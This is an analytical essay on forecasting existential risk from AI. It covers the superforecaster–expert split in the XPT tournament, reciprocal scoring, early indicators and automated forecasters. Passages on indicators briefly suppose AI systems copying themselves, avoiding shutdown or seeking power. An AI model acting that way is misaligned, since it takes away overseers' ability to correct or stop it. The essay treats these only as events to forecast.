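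Part of that sixfold difference may still come from different expectations about the technology. People can agree that AI will match human workers by 2070 but disagree about how far it will then surpass them, and the tournament had no question about that. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried than most, guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful it would become this century.

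The time horizon also explains some of the gap between the two groups. When the survey extended the date for extinction from 2100 to 2200, still assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' estimate rose from 1% to 3% and the experts' from 6% to 7%. The experts' estimate therefore went from six times the superforecasters' to a little over twice.

### Four months of argument

The organisers hoped that each side would learn from the other, since the experts knew the subjects and the superforecasters knew how to forecast. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other's views, despite rewards for persuasion. Even among the most active participants, few changed their minds. The Institute went back to a few of them in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their forecasts.

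This would be strange if the participants had been weighing evidence impartially. A superforecaster who learns that dozens of informed people estimate a risk to be eight times higher should usually move at least partway towards their estimate, and the experts had the same reason to move down. Karger and colleagues think it more likely that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely as the risk of an embarrassing score fell. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range.

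Participants also gave more ordinary reasons. In the comments on the Institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. Team-mates often took more than a week to reply, and by then this participant had forgotten the details. The team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and many of their notes seemed hasty. Another participant had never changed anyone's mind in a comment thread and kept wanting to set up calls. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

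Before the end, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. So there was less debate than the four-month length suggests, and the format might partly explain why the two sides didn't converge. But more time and better discussion may not be enough. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people in two groups, one that put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and one that put it at 0.12%, and these groups also remained far apart after long discussions.

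### Whether accurate forecasters worried less

Neither debate nor short-range accuracy has settled who is right about 2100. Once 38 of the questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their views on risks by 2100. The most accurate participants were not noticeably more or less worried than the least accurate. The correlations between accuracy and the various long-term risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

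Superforecasters as a group gave low estimates of the risk from AI, but among the people in the tournament, accuracy on the questions that resolved was not associated with giving either low or high estimates. This undermines the argument that the risk is probably low because good forecasters think it is.

The Institute's correlation between short-range scores and long-range beliefs is much weaker evidence about skill transfer. A direct test would compare people's short-range scores with their long-range scores, but nobody has a long-range score yet. The correlation could be near zero for several reasons even if short-range skill does carry over.

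Most importantly, people who disagreed about 2100 often agreed about the next few years. Suppose one participant gives extinction through AI a 0.1% chance and another gives it 20%, but both give a 30% chance to some benchmark result in 2024. They will get the same score on the benchmark question whatever happens. The two groups' forecasts for AI benchmarks in 2030 hardly differed, so their scores on those questions may not differ much either.

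A short-range score is also a noisy measure of skill when it rests on 38 questions, several of which depended on the same advances in AI. Noise in a measurement shrinks its correlation with anything else:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill. Suppose it was 0.3 and the comparison included everyone who finished the tournament, which the dropout rates suggest was about 111 people. With that many people, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.19 to be statistically significant. An observed correlation of zero would then be compatible with any true correlation between about −0.35 and 0.35, because 0.19 / √0.3 ≈ 0.35. So the result makes a strong link between skill and worry unlikely, but a moderate link in either direction could easily have gone undetected.

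The participants were also similar in skill, with little difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups. Height helps a great deal in basketball, but it is a poor predictor of who scores most among professionals because nearly all of them are tall. A comparison that also included many poor forecasters might have found a link that this one missed.

Opposite errors may also have cancelled out. People who expected technology to advance quickly did better on AI and worse on carbon capture and hydrogen. If they were also the most worried about AI, their good and bad results would have averaged out, and overall accuracy would be unrelated to worry.

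One group may still be more likely to be right about 2100 than the other. Their risk estimates, 0.38% and 3%, are so far apart that at least one of them is badly wrong, but we can't tell which from the tournament's short-range scores. The Institute plans to repeat the comparison with the questions that resolve in 2030 and, eventually, those for 2050.

### Reasons to side with the superforecasters

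Many people study the dangers of AI because they already think the dangers are serious. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists consider AI a leading threat to humanity. If concern leads people into a field, the field's average estimate of the risk will be high whether or not the concern is justified.

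The experts who joined may have been unusual even within their fields. A commenter on the announcement suggested that a months-long tournament about the end of the world was a much stranger commitment for an academic than for someone who already forecasts as a hobby. The academics who agreed might therefore be especially open to unusual ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. The commenter proposed testing this by inviting academics from unrelated subjects, and predicted that those who accepted would also give high estimates.

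Selection of this kind makes the experts' average less informative, but we can't infer from it what an unselected group would have said. Some people may have entered the field because they studied the arguments and found them convincing. Superforecasters are also selected. They earned the title mostly on questions where the status quo held, and many of them have spent years discussing forecasts together, so they might share a bias towards expecting little change.

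Superforecasters could also appeal to base rates, which suggest that a forecaster who knew nothing else should start with a low probability. People have often predicted the end of the world, and it has never come. According to McCluskey, sceptics in the tournament remembered that the internet had done less for economic growth than its enthusiasts promised, and that claims for AI had been exaggerated for about 75 years.

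Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that the risk of extinction is low, because anyone alive to check would find no past extinctions, however high the risk had been. History is better evidence about catastrophes, since an event that killed a tenth of humanity would leave survivors to record it, and hardly any such events appear in recorded history. The base-rate argument is therefore stronger against the experts' 12% for catastrophe than against their 3% for extinction. But the historical record covers a world without AI systems that could match people at most work, and the groups disagree about whether it still applies to a world with such systems.

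### Reasons to side with the experts

The obvious reason to prefer experts is that they know more about AI, so they should be better at telling real advances from publicity stunts. McCluskey found that many superforecasters dismissed recent progress as more hype. One thought it was a great mystery how an AI system could ever understand causality, but began to reconsider after McCluskey pointed out existing research on the subject.

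McCluskey's account also weakens the case for the experts. He met only a small fraction of the participants, but he thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts among them, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. An expert in the XPT could be someone who had published on AI risk but never trained a large model. Forecasting extinction also takes knowledge of weapons, biology, government and war, where AI researchers have no special advantage.

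Experts can also point out that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did. Someone who gave a 2.3% chance to a gold medal that AI won within three years may well be wrong about 2060. But correcting those forecasts would not be enough to raise superforecasters' risk estimates to the experts' level. Even when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only 1%, while experts put it at 3% without that assumption. To reach 3%, superforecasters would also have to raise their estimate of how dangerous AGI would be. They may be underestimating the danger, since people who misjudge AI's abilities might also misjudge the harm it could cause, but no benchmark result can establish that.

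The tournament's workload may have hurt superforecasters more than experts. There were 59 questions, many of them about several dates, and the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 and look at others if possible. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few central issues, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Experts had formed their opinions over years, but a superforecaster new to the subject, with a few hours for it, might have relied on a general presumption against dramatic change. Some participants also recalled careless answers, including ones that gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050. Using medians reduces the effect of a few absurd answers but doesn't correct for a general lack of effort.

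Still, the experts' years of thought about AI risk had brought them no more feedback on extinction than the superforecasters had.

### How the weights change the answer

A reader who trusts both groups to some extent can combine their estimates. One way is to average the logarithms of their odds. If superforecasters get a weight of w and their estimate is s, while the experts' estimate is e, then

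pooled log-odds = w × ln(s / (1 − s)) + (1 − w) × ln(e / (1 − e))

Superforecasters' log-odds for extinction by 2100 are −5.57, and experts' are −3.48. A weighted average that gives superforecasters three quarters of the weight is about −5.05, or a probability of 0.64%. The table shows results for other weights, with the plain average of the two probabilities for comparison.

| Superforecasters' weight | Extinction, by log-odds | Extinction, by plain average | Catastrophe, by log-odds |
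|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 0.64% | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| Half | 1.1% | 1.7% | 5.2% |
| A quarter | 1.8% | 2.3% | 7.9% |

Lowering the weight from three quarters to a quarter nearly triples the estimated extinction risk. The tournament's results don't show which weight is right, so readers have to choose based on the arguments above.

The method of averaging also matters. A plain average depends almost entirely on the larger number. If superforecasters had said 0.0038% instead of 0.38%, the plain average with equal weights would fall only from 1.7% to 1.5%, but the log-odds average would fall from 1.1% to 0.11%. Averaging log-odds is better if people make a meaningful distinction between one in 260 and one in 26,000. The public's answers varied greatly with the wording of the question, which is a reason to doubt that everyone makes this distinction.

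Every figure in the table also rests on the assumption that the truth lies between the two medians, which Alexander didn't accept. Before reading the results, he had put the risk of extinction through AI at 33%, and he felt some pressure to defer to so many experts and skilled forecasters. But McCluskey's account of the arguments inside the tournament didn't impress him, and he lowered his estimate only to 20% or 25%. He noted that the two groups in the tournament had also refused to defer to each other.

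The weights hardly matter for some decisions. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats. Superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI only when they were asked, after the tournament, to divide an imaginary $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these threats. They could think AI less dangerous than the experts did and still consider it the most neglected problem.

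### How the dates for general AI have changed

The two groups also disagreed in 2022 about when AI would match people. One XPT question asked when a single system could pass a demanding two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, and learn a difficult Atari game from at most 100 hours of play. Hadshar gives medians of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for AI experts, though only nine AI experts answered. Superforecasters' 90% interval ran from 2035 to 2120.

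The Institute asked LEAP, its newer panel, about AGI in April and May 2026. Its definition had two parts:

- A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did.

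| Forecast | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: median year for the four-part test | 2060 | 2046 |
| 2022: chance that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| 2026: chance that most of LEAP agrees AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| 2026: median year, if that happens | 2047 | 2050 |

The 2026 dates assume that AGI will come before 2100, which experts gave an 80% chance. On that condition, they gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, or about 40% and 60% overall. Their overall chance therefore reaches 50% around 2057. In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute words the definition of AGI differently, requiring AI to outperform the best people at most non-physical work.

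In 2022, superforecasters' median date was 14 years later than the experts', and by 2026 it was three years earlier. This reversal is less certain than it looks, because the questions and the people differed. LEAP's experts include many economists and policy specialists, while the XPT's figure came from nine people who specialised in AI. These differences could entirely account for the experts' apparent move from 2046 to 2050. The superforecasters' move is harder to explain this way, since their date became 13 years earlier even though LEAP's standard seems more demanding. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by five kinds of expert, also found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, and considered none of them especially reliable.

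Better evidence of a change comes from panellists who answered the same question twice. LEAP asked them in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. In about nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which more than halved the gap between the two groups.

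Superforecasters and experts could agree on when AGI will arrive and still disagree about the risk of extinction. For example, both groups might now put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 60%, roughly what LEAP's answers imply, while keeping their 2022 views of the danger. Superforecasters would then put the chance of extinction by 2100 through AGI at 0.6%, and experts would put it at 3.6%. Both figures would be higher than before, and the experts' would still be six times the superforecasters'. However, 60% may be too high for the older definition of AGI, because LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, and either group may have changed its view of the danger since 2022. Superforecasters still seem more hopeful than experts. In the 2026 survey, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts.

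## Substitutes for outcomes that lie decades away

Prizes do little to encourage accurate forecasts about 2100. If savings earn 4% a year, a dollar promised for that year is worth

1 / 1.04⁷⁴ ≈ $0.055

in 2026, or between five and six cents.

Bets on extinction work even less well. A contract that pays a dollar if humanity dies out is worthless, because nobody would be alive to collect. A contract that pays a dollar in 2100 if humanity survives would be worth 5.47 cents to someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.38% and 5.32 cents to someone who puts it at 3%. A tiny change in interest rates would change the contract's price by more than this difference.

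Scott Alexander's post *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021) discusses a chain of markets as a way to avoid waiting decades for a bet to settle. Traders today would bet on the price in a second market five years from now, traders in that market would bet on the price in a third, and only traders in the last market would bet on the event itself. Each bet would settle within five years. Someone who thinks the right price is 52 cents when the market price is 50 would expect to gain only 4% over that time, so the organisers could offer larger payouts for guessing which range the later price will fall in. But every group of traders except the last would be paid for predicting what the next group believes, and in a market on extinction the last group could never collect on a "yes".

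### Paying people to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring also pays forecasters for predicting opinions, but it can pay them within days. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe the steps:

1. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records.
2. They divide them into two groups that cannot communicate.
3. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group.
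4. The organisers pay each person according to how close she came, with the prize shrinking as the squared distance grows.

The organisers then treat the answers as forecasts of the event. This makes sense only if the best way to predict the other group is to work out the truth. Karger and colleagues examine when that holds by imagining three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each could answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. All three win a prize if their answers match, so they might all settle on zero. But if one forecaster always does the modelling and the other two know it, only 500 million can win. This also requires that forecasters who do the modelling expect each other to reach the same answer.

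Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that would resolve on June 30, covering topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They recruited 1,284 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. In one group, the five people with the most accurate forecasts would win $100 each. In another, the prizes would go to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The control group was told that five winners would be chosen at random. The table gives each group's median error, on a scale where the control group's mean is zero and lower is better.

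| Group | Error of best guesses | Error of full ranges | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lot | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Prizes for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| The 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Reciprocal scoring improved people's best guesses almost as much as ordinary scoring did. It produced about two thirds as much improvement as ordinary scoring for full ranges, in which people also said how low or high the answer might be. So people can forecast well when they are rewarded only for matching others.

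The superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing for accuracy on questions that would resolve within four weeks, so forecasters trying to match them had good reason to think carefully about the weather and the oil price. Members of a panel answering questions about 2100 would have no outcome to be scored against, and they might be guessing too.

### When everyone shares an error

The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards people for guessing a mistake that everyone else makes. Karger and colleagues' own model shows how this could happen. A forecaster in the model cares about the truth, with weight α, and about matching the others, with weight π, which grows with the prize. Her best answer is

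(α × her own estimate + π × what she expects others to say) / (α + π)

Suppose a forecaster believes a risk is 3% but expects the others to say 0.5%. If she cares equally about the prize and the truth, she should answer 1.75%. If she cares three times as much about the prize, she should answer about 1.1%. A larger prize encourages more effort, but it also moves her answer further from what she believes. The model avoids this conflict by assuming that everyone's evidence is unbiased, so she has no reason to expect the others to be wrong.

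Karger and colleagues reply that organisers should use only forecasters with strong records. Superforecasters have been well calibrated on many subjects, so someone who assumes they will be biased will usually lose money. They give a similar answer to the worry that people will ignore facts that only they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and anyone who finds it can tell the rest of the team.

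The reply is convincing for forecasts of next month's oil price, but for forecasts about AI in 2100 it assumes what we want to find out. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) acknowledge that nobody has tested whether selecting and training superforecasters produces teams that can judge extreme risks. They see good statistical reasons to expect the benefits of selection and training to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues also concede that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They call reciprocal scores a "silver standard", to be trusted only where they have been shown to reduce noise or bias, or to predict real outcomes.

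A second experiment on reciprocal scoring shows why agreement between forecasters isn't proof of accuracy. In the summer of 2020, two teams of proven forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast of deaths without any sudden change of policy was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The actual figures were about 379,000 for 2020 and almost 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021.

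Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards said their reported forecasts had sometimes differed from their true beliefs, though they put the average difference at only 15%. *Mantic Monday 11/15* raises another doubt about such agreement, since forecasters who search for the best research on a policy may all find the same paper and repeat its conclusions.

Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to work hard on questions that would otherwise offer no reward. It also gives them quick feedback, but only about how other forecasters think. It can reveal skill if people who predict their peers well also predict events well, as they seem to over short horizons. Karger and colleagues projected that the accuracy of such forecasts would decline more slowly with time than that of ordinary ones, because quick feedback would make people more careful. They proposed to test this by comparing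 forecasts of opinion made in 2022 with events in the following years.

### The XPT's best judges of opinion

The XPT was the largest use of reciprocal scoring on existential risks. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. On its face, this supports the superforecasters' low estimates.

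The lower estimates from participants who were better at predicting others' answers are weak evidence that low estimates are right. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so a participant with typical views can predict the rest easily, whether or not those views are correct. The pattern may also partly reflect the difference between superforecasters and experts. Superforecasters gave lower estimates, and their long practice in tournaments may have made them better at guessing how other forecasters would answer.

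People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. A single difference in outlook could therefore explain the results for all these risks, so we shouldn't count each one as a separate confirmation. When the Institute later scored 38 questions against real outcomes, forecasters' accuracy was unrelated to how worried they were about long-range risks. Judging forecasters by how well they predicted opinion therefore led to a different conclusion about whom to believe than judging them by how well they predicted events.

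A commenter on the Institute's announcement offered some contrary evidence. Several forecasters and groups that had done unusually well in Alexander's annual contests, including Samotsvety, estimated a higher risk from AI than the average superforecaster did. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and included only those they had happened to notice.

### Indicators that resolve sooner

Another approach is to find a question that will be settled by 2030 and whose answer would change people's forecasts for 2100. The answer has to be uncertain as well as informative. Karger and colleagues give the example of a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, which would greatly raise the risk of extinction but is so unlikely that asking about it would probably teach us nothing. Minor naval clashes in the South China Sea are much more likely, but they would barely change anyone's estimate of that risk.

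We measure how useful an indicator is by asking each forecaster for three numbers: the probability that the event will happen, and her long-range forecasts if it does and if it doesn't. In the Forecasting Research Institute's two examples, a forecaster who is worried about AI and a sceptic have different indicators, each with a 20% chance of happening. The worried forecaster's might be a major advance in AI safety, which would reassure her, and the sceptic's might be an AI system caught seeking power.

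| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, as she sees it now | 25% | 1% |
| If the indicator event happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| If it does not happen | 29.7% | 0.41% |

Her two conditional forecasts have to average out to her present one. For the worried forecaster,

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If they averaged 20%, she would already expect to lower her forecast and should do so now. Although she can't predict the direction of the change, she can predict its average size. There is a 20% chance that she will move down by 18.8 percentage points and an 80% chance that she will move up by 4.7, so

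expected size of change = 0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7 ≈ 7.5 points

The same calculation for the sceptic gives 0.95 points, which is nearly as large as her whole forecast.

We can also compare the indicator with an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. The worried forecaster expects a log score of 0.562 on the long-range question. She expects that learning the indicator's result would lower this to 0.533, while an oracle would lower it to zero. The indicator therefore provides about 5% of the improvement an oracle would (0.029 / 0.562). For the sceptic, the figure is about 9%.

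Those percentages may look small, but they are about the best that a team of forecasters found in two months of searching.

### The search for indicators

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that could settle their disagreement. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were domain experts.

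For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This is broader than the XPT's question about extinction.

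The median worried participant moved from 25% to 20%, and the median sceptic from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even the worried group's small move had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take more notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The participants had more success at understanding each other. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so we can't attribute the disagreement to the confusion or lack of effort that critics of the XPT had suspected.

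One of the strongest indicators was whether METR or a similar organisation would report by 2030 that AI systems had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves without help and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics generally didn't trust theoretical arguments about such abilities but said a real demonstration would shift their views. The worried participants said they would be somewhat reassured if years of further progress produced no such finding.

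The Institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Growth in AI's general abilities and AI's near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, seemed to be weaker indicators.

The figure is small partly because the gap is measured in percentage points. If the sceptics raised their forecast tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.2%, most people would call that a major change of mind, but the gap between the group medians would also narrow by only about 5%. The worried group's estimate accounts for nearly all of the gap in percentage points, so only an indicator that reassured that group could close much of it.

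There is also a limit to how much a single indicator can be expected to narrow a disagreement. If both sides think an event equally likely, the difference between their forecasts will stay the same on average, because each side expects its own forecast to average out to its present value. An indicator can be expected to bring the sides together only if they disagree about how likely it is, or if it might reverse their positions. The Institute similarly argues that if one question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, the people involved would already disagree less.

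The two groups were also unsure about different things. The worried group's best indicators mostly concerned research on keeping AI systems under control, while the sceptics' concerned lethal technologies and signs that AI systems were seeking power. Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. Such a change might mean that something important had happened, but members who followed their peers could also be adopting an error.

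Most of the disagreement was about what happens after 2030. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. No event by 2030 could show whether that change will take decades or centuries. The worried group put the chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

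Indicators give forecasters some of the feedback that distant questions lack, by showing within a few years whether they misjudged the near future of AI. They also make a surprise harder to explain away, since each forecaster has said in advance how it should change her mind. They can show who forecasts AI better over several years, but not whether a forecaster was right to move from 25% to 6.2% rather than to 15%, because nobody can score a conditional forecast for 2100 before then. The Institute leaves open how far we should trust whichever group does better on the questions for 2030.

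### Questions that begin with "if"

Indicator questions are one kind of conditional question. Karger and colleagues propose joining several conditional questions into a tree, in which forecasters predict a second event depending on whether the first happens, and so on to the distant outcome. In an invented example, forecasters give a 45% chance of extremely fast economic growth by 2045 if AI does well on a programming test by 2030, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. A question about whether the Boston Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series would be a useless start to the tree, because the answer wouldn't change their growth forecast.

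A branching question's rating is the difference between the average forecasts on its two branches, divided by the typical spread of opinion within each branch. The programming test, with average forecasts of 45% and 10%, would score (45 − 10) / 10, or 3.5, if the standard deviation within each branch were 10 percentage points. The rating favours questions that make forecasters agree once they know the answer, so it doesn't protect against a mistake they all share.

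Readers can also misinterpret a conditional forecast as a claim about causes. Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with mask mandates. Suppose a pandemic is equally likely to be severe, killing 400,000 people, or mild, killing 100,000. A mandate would cut deaths by 10% in either case, but governments would impose one in 80% of severe pandemics and only 20% of mild ones. A good forecaster would then expect

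- 306,000 deaths if there is a mandate
- 160,000 deaths if there isn't

Both forecasts are correct, but a careless reader would conclude that mandates nearly double the number of deaths. Similarly, governments might be more likely to restrict AI after a frightening accident. Forecasters could then give a higher probability of catastrophe if strict laws pass than if they don't, even if they think the laws would reduce the risk.

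This doesn't matter when the event is only an indicator, because a sign of danger need not cause the danger. For choosing policies, Karger and colleagues recommend asking what would happen if the government acted immediately and everything else stayed the same. The forecaster would then expect 225,000 deaths with the mandate and 250,000 without it. This question is clearer for policymakers, but if the government doesn't act, no outcome can show whether the first number was right. Forecasters then can't learn from events how accurate they were, and organisers can reward their answers only through something like reciprocal scoring.

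### Practice and faster selection

Simulations can quickly supply outcomes that would take decades to observe in the real world. Karger and colleagues suggest letting forecasters practise on computer models of the climate, pandemics or nuclear deterrence, including models in which small changes compound and get out of control. A forecaster could see hundreds of simulated centuries in an afternoon and check whether events she gives a 0.5% chance happen in about one run in 200. Her results would show how well she understands the model, but not how well the model matches the world. Karger and colleagues also note that a century of research has found it hard to make training on one subject carry over to another.

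Full accuracy scoring, from Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2025), aims to identify skilled forecasters sooner by using more of the forecasts people have already made, without waiting for every question to resolve. A simple way to score an open question is to compare each forecaster with the best combined forecast available. If that combined forecast, c, is the right probability, a forecaster's answer, p, affects only the (p − c)² part of her expected Brier score, so organisers can rank people by that part without knowing the outcome. If c is 30%, a forecaster who says 40% scores 0.01 and one who says 70% scores a worse 0.16. On a single question, this score is a better guide to skill than the outcome would be, because it removes the luck of whether the event happens. This approach could help organisers find the best forecasters in a new group after weeks rather than years.

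But the ranking is only as accurate as the combined forecast. In Steinhardt's contest, anyone who had correctly predicted a MATH score of 50% for June 2022 would have ranked near the bottom until the question closed. In a contest about 2100, an equally accurate forecaster could rank near the bottom for the rest of her life.

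## The case for automating forecasts

An automated forecaster, a system that produces probabilities without human judgement on each question, might get much more practice at long-range forecasting than a person can, because researchers can ask it about the past as well as the future. People who favour automation make four separate claims for it:

1. Machines can answer thousands of questions cheaply.
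2. A machine's method can stay the same while researchers test it at every horizon, from a week to several decades.
3. Researchers can rerun its reasoning with one input changed, to see what difference that input makes.
4. A model trained only on old text could forecast events that have already happened, so researchers could score its long-range forecasts now.

The easiest claim to support is that automated forecasts cost less. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks per problem. In August 2025, one research group ran an automated forecaster on 250 questions a night for a week.

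Automating forecasts would solve some problems that human forecasters have had. The XPT's participants faced 59 questions and could give little attention to many of them. A machine could answer them all, along with hundreds of short-range questions about unlikely events. The short-range results would show whether events it gives a 0.4% chance happen less often than events it gives a 3% chance. But answering more questions about 2100 would not make any of them resolve sooner.

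### How an automated forecaster works

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system that they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. It answers a yes-or-no question in four steps:

1. Ten copies of a language model research the question separately. Each one chooses its own search terms, reads the results, and uses them to decide what to search for next.
2. Each copy writes out its reasoning and gives a probability.
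3. Another copy, the supervisor, looks for disagreements among the ten, such as two different base rates for the same event. It runs more searches to settle them and proposes a new probability. The system uses that number if the supervisor reports high confidence, and otherwise takes the average of the ten.
4. A formula moves the result away from 50%.

The last step corrects a habit of language models, which tend to hedge. They may give 60% when the evidence justifies 85%. The formula, known as Platt scaling, multiplies the log-odds by a constant:

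new log-odds = √3 × old log-odds

The adjustment turns 60% into 67%, 85% into 95%, and 10% into 2%. Alur and colleagues took the constant from earlier research so that nobody could accuse them of fitting it to their own test questions.

The table shows how much each part contributed on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark the Forecasting Research Institute uses to compare automated forecasters with superforecasters.

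| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Without search | 0.1230 |
| One run with search | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs with search | 0.1140 |
| With the supervisor added | 0.1125 |
| Full system, with Platt scaling | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.1110 |

Averaging ten runs helps because it removes some of the noise in a model's answers to the same question. Lower noise was also the largest part of superforecasters' advantage over untrained people.

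The system overtook the superforecasters only at the last step, a formula that added no new information. Alur and colleagues therefore applied the same formula to the superforecasters' answers, using the constant that suited those answers best, and the system still did slightly better. The difference between 0.1076 and 0.1110 is small enough to be chance. On a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets, the system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111. Combining the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, gave 0.106, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the market price did not.

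### Changing one input

Researchers can easily rerun an automated forecaster without the news it used the first time, which they can't do with a human superforecaster. Alur and colleagues used this method to find out what their system's accuracy depended on. The table gives its Brier scores on the 76 ForecastBench questions that came from prediction markets.

| | Without the market price | With the market price |
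|---|---|---|
| Without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| With search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored about 0.096. Earlier researchers had found that search did not help automated forecasters. This experiment suggests that was because they used cruder searches and often gave the system a market price, which already reflected much of the news.

Companies use the same method to improve their products. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes how developers give a system a snapshot of old data, change its instructions, and see whether it would have forecast a past event better.

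Rerunning an automated forecast with a different input shows how the forecast changes, but the change may not be sensible. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, that a system asked to assume very fast AI progress raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what would follow. In the Institute's tests, the systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. This matters for long-range forecasting because a system that judged conditional questions well might screen thousands of possible early indicators of AI catastrophe, whereas a team of people spent two months on a short list.

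The Institute is testing systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, and play it forward many times to see the range of outcomes and measure the effect of the change. As with other simulations, a good score would show that the system can predict the game.

### Results against the best human forecasters

Automated forecasters improved quickly between 2025 and 2026. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best language model on ForecastBench, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that language models would match superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026, the institute reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with one from Cassi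 AI ranked highest.

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. "Dataset" questions are generated from templates and concern published figures, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent incidents. "Market" questions come from forecasting platforms and more often concern one-off events. Machines matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, which is less surprising, since looking up a lot of data and calculating base rates helps on those questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that superforecasters still led the nearest machine on market questions in April, by 80.3 points to 75.8. By July, Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions too.

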